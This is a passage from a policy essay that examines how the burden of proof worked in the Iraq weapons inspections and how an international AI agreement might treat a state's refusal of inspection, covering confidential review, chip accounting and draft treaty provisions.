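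Iraq had also lied too often for inspectors to accept its word. It disguised Al Hakam as a civilian plant and admitted making biological agents only on 1 July 1995, after UNSCOM had gathered overwhelming evidence. Even then it denied having put them in weapons. After Kamel defected to Jordan that August, Iraq handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm and gave a new account that acknowledged biological weapons. In 1998 an Iraqi official said that 16 warheads had contained anthrax and five botulinum toxin, reversing the earlier figures. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, this contradicted what the Iraqis who had filled and destroyed the warheads had been saying for three years.

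Disputes over access added to the suspicion. In September 1991 Iraqi guards held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents they had found. In July 1992 officials kept UNSCOM out of the Agriculture Ministry for about three weeks. Iraq also refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because, according to the Iraq Survey Group, it equated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions. In 1996 UNSCOM accepted rules that let only a small team enter sites Iraq called sensitive.

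Some people in the programme had reasons of their own to conceal the truth. Taha's staff told the Survey Group they had been too frightened to tell the regime about the dumping at Radwaniyah, an area the Special Republican Guard protected. They also thought a new account would complicate matters with the UN without changing the material balance. The investigators could not establish how many senior officials knew, so Iraq's own leaders may have been unable to give inspectors a correct history.

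Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a trap that Saddam's government was in from 1991 to 2003. Further revelations made the Council less likely to lift sanctions because they proved earlier declarations false, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. She adds that the trap was made worse by "principal-agent problems", which arise when leaders rely on subordinates who know more than they do and have different interests. The silence about Radwaniyah is a good example.

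American policy reduced Iraq's incentive to be honest. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations, and other American officials said they expected the sanctions to last as long as Saddam stayed in power. Saddam had another reason for secrecy. He told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried inspectors would show Iran how vulnerable Iraq was.

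### How "unaccounted for" became "possessed"

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In November 2002 Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and demanded immediate access to any site. UNMOVIC started work on 27 November and by mid-February had carried out more than 400 inspections without notice at more than 300 sites. Iraq had refused inspectors entry in the past, but it almost always let UNMOVIC's teams in promptly. Scientists were still reluctant to talk to inspectors without an official present.

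President George W. Bush had already described the missing material as a stockpile in a speech in October 2002. He said inspectors thought Iraq had probably produced two to four times the biological agents it had admitted, and called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". He used an estimate of production in 1990 to describe what Iraq owned twelve years later, although UNSCOM's estimate did not cover how much Iraq had since destroyed or how much had decayed.

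On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had a stockpile of between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. He also argued that Iraq's behaviour showed it was concealing efforts to make more weapons. In a reply that ReliefWeb published, Iraq answered that nobody could conceal such production. This was a poor argument, because Iraq had disguised Al Hakam for four years. Iraq made a stronger point when it noted that inspectors had found no sign of new production.

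Tony Blair made the inference most openly in the House of Commons on 18 March. He listed what inspectors had been unable to account for, including 10,000 litres of anthrax, and called the idea that Saddam had destroyed such weapons on his own "palpably absurd". Iraq had done almost exactly that in 1991. Kamel had told UN officials in 1995 that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. British and American leaders cited his defection as proof that Iraq lied, but left out this statement.

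Hans Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, had repeatedly warned the Council against the inference. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document suggested about 13,000. The other 6,500 would have contained an estimated 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In his briefing of 14 February, Blix said of the 1,000 tonnes, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but added that he could not exclude the possibility. He also told the Council that Powell's evidence of Iraqis cleaning up sites before inspections could have a different interpretation.

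Blix never suggested that Iraq had met its burden of proof. According to USINFO (2003), a US government news service, he said in the same briefing that finding the missing evidence was not the inspectors' task and that Iraq had to tackle it "squarely". These positions are consistent, because Iraq could fail to prove that it had destroyed the chemical agent without anyone having shown that the agent still existed.

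UNMOVIC's own list of unresolved issues blurred this distinction when it stated the presumption about anthrax. Its treatment of intelligence reports also shows how hard it was for Iraq to clear itself. Inspectors followed up reports of underground weapons plants, in some cases with ground-penetrating radar, and found nothing of special interest. They noted, correctly, that Iraq might have dismantled such a plant before they arrived, so an empty site did little to remove the suspicion.

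On 7 March Blix told the Council that Iraq's cooperation had improved but was still not "immediate", and that the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", according to Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*. By then Iraq was destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, and digging up a site where it had destroyed bombs in 1991. The excavation answered some of UNMOVIC's questions about the bombs. Iraq also proposed using advanced technology to measure what it had poured away at Al Hakam, but UNMOVIC doubted this would settle the anthrax question.

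### What the inquiries concluded

In 2005 an American commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It criticised analysts for in effect reversing the burden of proof, by looking for proof that Iraq had no active programmes instead of proof that it did. In 12 years the agencies had not produced one analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions or avoid being caught. The new evidence was also poor. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The Survey Group later concluded that two trailers suspected of being such laboratories were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

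Lord Butler's review for the British government (2004) found that British analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and later overcorrected. Worst-case estimates lost their caveats and became accepted wisdom. Butler was surprised that neither officials nor ministers had formally reassessed the intelligence in early 2003, while UNMOVIC's inspections were finding so little.

The Iraq Inquiry similarly found in 2016 that the British government had presented the threat with a certainty that the evidence did not justify, and that no one in the intelligence assessment or policy community had examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons.

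Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, was less convinced that better methods would have produced the right answer. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he agreed that analysts had been overconfident and had treated a lack of evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception. But he considered their main inference plausible because Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden a biological programme and accepted years of sanctions, and an arsenal seemed to explain this better than any alternative. Jervis argued that careful analysts should have been less certain but would probably still have thought that Iraq had weapons.

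His argument is persuasive for the period before inspectors returned. An analyst in 2001 would have found it hard to imagine that Saddam had destroyed his weapons and was suffering sanctions because he could not prove it. The argument is weaker for March 2003. By then inspectors had spent more than three months checking sites, including some that American and British intelligence had suggested, and had found none of the stocks that governments had described. This should have reduced confidence that the stocks existed much more than it did.

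### The case that suspicion was sound

Suspicion was justified in the early 1990s. Iraq was running Al Hakam, the plant where it had made anthrax, while denying that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. Inspectors who took its cooperation at face value would have missed the programme, and Al Hakam was destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision in 1996 only because distrust of Iraq persisted. The Survey Group concluded that until then Iraq had intended to preserve its ability to make biological weapons and resume making them when the opportunity arose.

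Iraq also remained in breach until the war. The Survey Group judged that Iraq had never disclosed how much anthrax it had really produced or how it had disposed of its stocks. One official kept bacterial seed stocks until the Survey Group recovered them in 2003. Iraq's intelligence service had run small biological laboratories that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC knew about. In late 2002, weeks before inspectors returned, officials reportedly collected documents that showed discrepancies between the munitions Iraq had made and those it had used or destroyed. The intelligence service took away the 16 boxes of papers to hide or destroy them.

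An inspector who learned of the boxes in January 2003 would have had good reason to suspect hidden weapons. Iraq more likely withheld them to avoid new questions about its inconsistent account, but nobody outside the government could have known that. Iraq's difficulty was therefore partly its own fault. It could not have produced a complete material balance, but it could have admitted its January 1991 production, asked its scientists what they had done with the anthrax, and handed over the boxes.

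None of this shows that Iraq had weapons in 2003. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had hidden biological weapons after the destruction of 1991, or that it had plans for a new biological programme after 1996. In August 1995, after Kamel defected, Husam Amin, the official who dealt with the inspectors, wrote to Saddam's son Qusay to list the secrets Kamel might reveal. His list included several undeclared activities but no existing chemical or biological weapons, which supports the first finding.

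### What the missing anthrax was evidence of

UNMOVIC had good evidence that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared, weaker evidence that Iraq had not destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam, and very little evidence that any survived in 2003. Governments combined these claims, so the strong evidence of undeclared production made the claim that anthrax survived look much better supported than it was.

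The gap in Iraq's account was poor evidence that a stock survived. Iraq would have been unable to prove it had destroyed the 10,000 litres whether it had kept them or had secretly poured them into the ground and burned the records. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the gap should barely have changed anyone's estimate.

The gap was more useful for deciding where to look. It led inspectors to interview the staff of particular plants and dig at particular sites, which could produce evidence that did distinguish between the two possibilities. The excavations of early 2003, for example, confirmed that Iraq had destroyed most of the bombs it said it had destroyed.

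### What the burden of proof could decide

Resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq, so sanctions would continue while the facts remained uncertain. This was reasonable in 1991, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and knew far more about its arsenal than anyone else. Sanctions gave it a reason to share that knowledge, although ordinary Iraqis bore much of the hardship.

But a rule about who loses when the facts are uncertain does not make the facts clearer. If a tenant must prove that he paid his rent and has lost the receipt, a court may order him to pay again. The order does not show that he kept the money, and prosecutors could not use it to convict him of fraud. According to the Silberman-Robb commission, American analysts made this mistake when they treated Iraq's failure to prove it had disarmed as a reason to believe that it had not.

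The burden also works as an incentive only if the state can still meet it. On botulinum toxin, another of Iraq's biological agents, UNMOVIC noted that Iraq had declared its production records destroyed, and that there was "very little prospect" of verifying the quantities without such records. It still asked Iraq for complete records. It also doubted that any toxin left from 1991 would still be active, so Iraq had to account for a substance that was probably no longer harmful.

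UNMOVIC suggested a better approach in its introduction. Where Iraq could not resolve an old question, stronger monitoring might make up for the missing proof. Regular inspections of every large fermenter in the country could not have shown what happened to the anthrax of 1991, but they could have made it much harder to produce more. Monitoring would not have found a small hidden stock, so the Council would still have had to accept some risk.

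### Who decided what the gaps meant

Under Resolution 687 the Security Council was to decide whether Iraq had complied. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2003), Council members seemed to agree in March 2003 that Iraq had not cooperated fully, especially on substance, but disagreed about whether to continue inspections or go to war. France, Russia, China and Germany had supported more inspections at the February meeting. Nearly everyone therefore accepted that Iraq had failed to prove it was disarmed, and the dispute was mostly about how to respond.

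The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution but withdrew it on 17 March without a vote. The American and British governments argued that earlier resolutions already authorised force because Iraq was in breach. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by acting without majority support, and that war was not yet a last resort. It did not rule on whether the war was legal.

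It is also uncertain how much the evidence mattered to the decision in Washington. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into two camps. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove the threat of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. If the second camp is right, even a complete set of fermenter records might not have prevented the war.

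On the first view, more time could have made a difference, because the evidence was changing. Continued inspections would have been expensive, since Iraq was cooperating largely under the threat of the troops in Kuwait, who could not stay indefinitely. Blix had asked for months more of inspections and had drafted a work programme for the remaining tasks. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, the day before the war began, and the Council never took a decision on the programme.

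## Whether an AI agreement should shift the burden onto states that invoke secrecy

No international agreement on AI provides for inspections yet, so this is still a question about how to design one. Iraq's experience suggests that putting the burden of proof on a state works only if an innocent state can meet it. An AI agreement could satisfy that condition by offering confidential review to a state that claims secrecy, and shifting the burden only if the state declines. But nobody has yet built a review that would let a government show what its classified computers are doing without exposing their other work.

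### What governments had agreed by November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on talks about advanced AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. The White House text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text is nearly the same but uses "AI" instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither passage provides for inspections or obliges either government to answer the other's questions.

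On 10 November, before another meeting between the two leaders, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next step to be an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Under this arrangement, a secrecy claim has no legal effect because neither government has promised access. If China asked about an incident at an American laboratory and got no answer, it could draw its own conclusions, but no court or inspectorate would be responsible for checking them.

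The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a full treaty, but it relies on members to report on themselves and has no inspectors. It also excludes national defence.

### What the draft treaties do with a refusal

Researchers have gone much further than governments. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an "asymmetric burden of proof". A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it can hardly prove that no team anywhere on its territory is doing a particular kind of work. The report identifies three partial remedies: inspectors can check what the state has declared, look for omissions, and use the fact that computing power is finite. If a state is known to have 100,000 advanced chips and accounts for 95,000, a secret project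 has to run on the other 5,000 or on chips that nobody knows about.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a detailed draft treaty meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters concede that they are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training. Governments would have to declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and let a new agency monitor it.

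If the agency has credible information about banned activity, a majority of its 15-member council can approve a challenge inspection. The state must grant access within 24 hours, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state can take more than four days to open a site. While they wait for access, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. Inspectors may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country unless the council changes the limit. The draft has a loophole because the inspected state must approve the members of the team. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but a government could still object to one name after another without formally refusing an inspection.

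The drafters did not attach a specific consequence to refusing an inspection. Under Article XI, if the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The drafters specified elsewhere that mistreating a whistleblower counts as a violation under this article, but they did not say the same about refusing an inspection. Since access "must be granted", the council could still fairly treat a refusal as a breach. It would then have the same remedies as for a banned training run, with no guidance on which to choose. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* explains that the drafters borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortened the time for answering a query from ten days to five.

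The protective actions could include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Under *Article XII*, a state may take them as a last resort when there is "credible evidence" that another is breaking the rules on training, chips or research. The article on inspections is not included, so refusing an inspection does not by itself justify an attack. But the attacking state judges the evidence for itself, and the council reviews the decision afterwards. The draft's definitions make this more dangerous, because unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, and the draft has no procedure for rebutting that assumption. A government could therefore infer a banned training run from a refused inspection, assume the run was aimed at superintelligence, and launch an air strike. Governments made a similar leap in 2003, when they treated anthrax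 that Iraq had not accounted for as a stockpile.

Two other provisions in the draft handle missing information better. A state that wants to do a medium-sized training run must give the agency supervised access to the data, and the agency may forbid the run if the state does not. If the agency cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the state must switch them off. Neither provision requires anyone to guess what the state is hiding. As in the Indus award, the state that wants to go ahead must support its own case. But inspectors can confirm that chips are off only if they know where the chips are.

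A revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), keeps the 24-hour deadline but requires the council to approve a challenge inspection by consensus. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, which would give governments fewer reasons to refuse. However, the treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Inspectors are supposed to report only what is relevant to the agreement, so confidential review of an American site would depend entirely on what they left out of their reports.

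### Why an innocent government would keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections reveal more than compliance, and their argument applies strongly to computers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives the example of a cluster that hosts permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. Suppose a defence ministry keeps 20,000 chips in one building. Most analyse satellite images, and some train a translation model well under the treaty's limit. To check the translation model, an inspector would want to know the number of chips, how they are connected, how much electricity they use and what code they run. The same information would let the inspector estimate how many images the ministry can process in a day and how quickly it could switch the building to other work in a crisis.

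The location of the chips may itself be secret. Harack and colleagues point out that a military that considers chips crucial to its power will not want a rival to know where they all are. Daley warns that even a series of summary figures could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley also warns that a rival could store the figures and analyse them later with better tools, so a government cannot be sure how much it is giving away.

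Governments may also worry about the inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the $80,000 to $130,000 that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn at leading AI companies. They raise this pay gap as a problem for recruiting and keeping staff, but it also gives a government reason to fear that someone who has studied its best model will soon work for a foreign competitor.

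The country with the most advanced AI models has the most to lose from inspections. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If an inspection revealed the methods behind that lead, China could gain months of progress, while the United States would learn less from a similar inspection in China. An American refusal to allow inspection would therefore be weaker evidence of a violation than a refusal by a country with little worth copying.

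Managed access is also harder to arrange, because AI inspectors have no test as narrow as a chemical analysis for banned substances. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Daley argues that a monitoring system should let inspectors learn whether a state is complying without learning its secrets, and let the state check what the inspectors collected. He thinks it is unproven that monitoring advanced chips can do this against a hostile government.

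Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how confidential review might work. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the state's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. They could also test a model on chips with a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

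Until the missing technology exists, governments could use physical inspections, which Scher and Thiergart think can often replace it. But a government with a classified site has the most reason to refuse this kind of inspection.

### Two rules from European law

The European Union already has penalties for withholding evidence about AI, though they apply to companies. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, and can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may also ask for access to the source code. Article 101 allows it to fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to supply the information, supplies misleading information or denies access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's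 timetable gave the Commission the power to impose these fines from August 2026.

The same maximum fine applies to companies that break the Act's other rules on these models, so a company with something to hide cannot lower its maximum by refusing access. To impose the fine, the Commission only has to show that the company refused intentionally or negligently, and does not need to conclude that the withheld model is dangerous.

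Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, also of 2024, a court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds evidence the court has ordered it to disclose. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption. Before the court can order disclosure, the person seeking compensation must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be limited to relevant evidence and to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets. The directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

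If an AI-controlled heating system caught fire and the manufacturer would not release its logs, the court would presume that the system was defective. The owner would still have to prove the damage and, unless a separate presumption applied, that the defect caused it. The directive thus limits the presumption to the issue the withheld evidence would have helped to settle.

Both rules depend on authorities that have power over the company. A regulator can fine a company 3% of its turnover, but a treaty council could not make China pay a comparable fine. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers no guidance on the secrecy claims that would matter most in a treaty. The directive's procedure would be easier to borrow. A treaty body could presume something against a state only after the accuser had made a plausible case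 and the accused state had been given a protected way to answer it.

### A hundred challenged sites

An example with 100 challenged sites, 10 of them violating the treaty, shows how much the protected way to answer matters. At the earlier refusal rates, 90% for violators and 60% for compliant states, 9 violators and 54 compliant sites refuse if the only options are to admit the inspectors or refuse. As before, about one refusal in seven comes from a violator.

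If the agency also offers confidential review, and five in six of the compliant sites that would have refused accept it, 45 sites accept and 9 still refuse. Assuming violators cannot pass the review, the 9 violators keep refusing too, so half of the 18 refusals come from violators.

| Situation | Violators that refuse | Compliant sites that refuse | Share of refusals from violators |
|---|---|---|---|
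| No confidential review | 9 | 54 | 14% |
| Review that no violator can pass | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Review that 4 of the 9 violators can pass | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 30 violating sites instead of 10, and a review that no violator can pass | 27 | 7 | 79% |

The assumption about the review is crucial. If four violators could accept the review and pass it by deception, refusals would be weaker evidence. More seriously, those four would make up 8% of the 49 sites that passed, barely less than the 10% in the original group, so passing would give almost no grounds for reassurance.

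The last row shows why it helps to make an accuser present credible evidence first. When 30 of the challenged sites are violating, a violation is fairly likely if the state refuses after an offer of review.

A probability of 50% is still far below any demanding standard of proof. To raise it to 95%, the council would need other evidence 19 times as likely to appear at a violating site as at a compliant one. Without the review, the evidence would have to be 114 times as likely. An intelligence report that nobody else can check, for instance, would be unlikely to meet the higher figure.

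### Five possible rules

An AI agreement could adopt one of the following rules or combine several of them.

1. A refusal has no consequence. The agency records it and relies on other evidence. Governments would find this rule the easiest to sign, but all 9 violators that refuse would carry on unless someone caught them in another way. The revised draft treaty estimates that intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100 chips, and that it is unclear whether they can find ones with 1,000. Finding the building also does not show what the chips inside are computing.

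2. The council may draw an adverse inference. This is the position of WTO panels, which have the power but seldom use it. If the agency did not offer confidential review, a council that inferred a violation from every refusal would be wrong six times in seven. A careful council would therefore rarely draw the inference, and a less careful one might draw it mainly against governments with few allies. In either case, governments could not predict what a refusal would cost them.

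3. A rebuttable presumption of violation applies once a state has declined confidential review. In the example, the council would presume that 18 sites were violating and would be right about 9. The state could rebut the presumption by accepting the review late, or by producing other evidence, such as electricity records showing that the chips were idle. The presumption should also be narrow. It could cover whether the site carried out a training run above the limit, for instance, but it should not extend to whether the government meant to build superintelligence.

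4. The refusal is itself a breach, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the AI Act. If the council found that all 18 refusing states had broken their duty to give access, it would be right every time, because it would make no claim about what was in the buildings. The penalty has to be large enough that a violator would not simply accept it as the price of secrecy. The rule also depends on the review. Without it, the council would condemn the governments responsible for 54 compliant sites for protecting real secrets, and members might soon stop taking such findings seriously.

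5. A state that supplies listed evidence gets a presumption of compliance. As with India's ordinary forecasts under the Indus award, the accuser would then need specific evidence to overcome it. The list could include the confidential inventories of chips and other hardware that Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, models on the reports states send to the IAEA. She rates them as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

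Inspectors would need records of what the chips did as well as an inventory. The revised draft estimates that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, which is about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 such chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the state would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out one banned run. If it left 1% unexplained every month, the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a banned run after four months. Inspectors could easily get an incomplete account, as they did in Iraq, so the treaty would have to specify in advance how large a gap is acceptable.

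The presumption of compliance would also cover only the chips a state had declared. If better algorithms achieved the same results with fewer operations, a site could pass every check and still produce a model the treaty was meant to prevent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the members would have to revise the list about that often.

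### The case for shifting the burden

The best argument for presuming a violation is that a state that has declined a way to answer without exposing its secrets has lost its best excuse for not answering. The state holds all the evidence, and outsiders cannot get it any other way. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably verify compliance with AI regulation through their own surveillance, because computations are much harder to observe than buildings. If a secrecy claim ended the inquiry, a violator could avoid it by moving its banned training run into a military building.

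The argument is stronger because a violation can be quick. The revised draft estimates that 1,600 H100 chips working together at the same efficiency would finish a banned run in about a week, so a month of legal argument over a secrecy claim would outlast the violation. The state could then copy the finished model and store it elsewhere, and an inspection would come too late to prevent anything. Daley similarly says that a system which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Any rule that delays action until the doubt is resolved therefore benefits violators.

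A state with a data centre can also prepare its proof in advance, which Iraq had failed to do. Computers can record their work as they do it, and a treaty could require records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires governments to submit a register of their chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. A government that had known for years which records it must keep would have little excuse for not having them. The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to Congo in *Diallo*.

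The rule might also change where governments put their chips. A ministry that expected a presumption against closed sites would have reason to move its classified work to smaller, separate buildings so that it could open the large ones. This would be in line with Harack and colleagues' recommendation to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible.

### The case against it

The strongest objection is that the states that matter most might not join. Finke assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips. He argues that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, and that an agreement preserving too little sovereignty would make violations more likely. The United States or China might refuse to sign a treaty that could presume its intelligence agencies guilty, or might announce its withdrawal when the presumption was first applied to it,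 as North Korea did when the IAEA's Board demanded access to its waste sites. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal and the surrender or disabling of AI chips, but a government leaving over an inspection would probably not wait to hand over its chips.

The leading country may also not want a deal that gives others early warning of what it is doing. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If one side expected that, shifting the burden of proof would not make the treaty more attractive to it.

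Reciprocity is a better response to the objection than exempting military sites. A government that wants to see its rival's closed sites might accept the same rule for its own, provided that both trust the review. An exemption would avoid the objection, but violators could move to military buildings, where chips train a model just as well. Governments made a similar exemption in 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. They signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

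The other serious objection is the risk of false accusation, which matters more or less depending on what follows the presumption. If the consequence is extra monitoring or a pause in purchases of new chips, an innocent government with a real secret suffers a manageable loss. If the presumption counts as credible evidence to justify an attack, it could lead to war over a data centre that was analysing satellite images. The draft's assumption about purpose makes such a mistake easier to make.

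The accuser may also be acting in bad faith, like either of the two navies that wanted each other's patrol logs. Requiring the council to approve each request and limiting the number of inspections per year both reduce this risk, but a determined rival could still learn a lot from 20 inspections a year.

### Great powers and the council

The rule would be unfair if it applied only to weak states, and that depends on the council's voting rules. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, eight of the 15 members can approve a challenge inspection, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto. The revised draft requires consensus, so an accused state with a vote on the council could block an inspection instead of having to refuse it, and any member could do the same for an ally. The presumption would then apply only to states with neither a vote nor an ally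 on the council.

The majority rule is fairer, but it also has limits. The council could order an inspection of an American or Chinese site, but if the country refused, it could ignore most of the council's possible responses. The drafters suggest that the council could also take its recommendations to the UN Security Council, but both countries have a veto there.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not used formal challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would get around governments' reluctance to accuse, but it would probably send inspectors to many innocent sites. If only 2 of every 100 flagged sites were violating and the refusal rates stayed the same, about 16% of refusals would come from violators,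 even with confidential review. An automatic alert should therefore be enough to start an inspection, but a presumption of violation should require further evidence.

### Who would judge the secrecy claim

If the burden shifts when a state declines confidential review, states will dispute whether the review was secure. Canada objected to the WTO panel that the safe in the Brazilian mission was not secure enough, and Poland raised a similar objection about confidentiality at the European Court of Human Rights. A treaty body that designed the review and then ruled that a state was wrong to distrust it would persuade few governments.

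Members could reduce the problem by testing the method together before any dispute. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, and a panel that members jointly trust with the sensitive results. Governments could then approve a specific method for each kind of site. In a dispute, technical experts would decide only whether the agency had offered the approved review and whether the state had declined it. The political council would decide how to respond.

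This division of labour requires an institution. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. They argue that governments find it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as politically motivated. In a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, each would probably inspect the other and judge the result, as happened under New START. A formal burden of proof would mean little because no neutral body would apply it. The two governments would gain more from agreeing in advance which records would settle a question about a site, and what each could do if the other did not supply them.

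For a treaty with many members, a presumption of violation would be premature until a form of confidential review has been tested. In the meantime, members could treat a refusal of access as a breach with limited consequences, such as a suspension of chip purchases. They could also require a state to switch off declared chips whose use nobody can verify, and presume that states supplying the listed records are compliant. Members could add the presumption of violation once governments with classified sites had accepted a review in practice. Even then, it should not justify the use of force, since half of the sites presumed to be in violation in the example were compliant.
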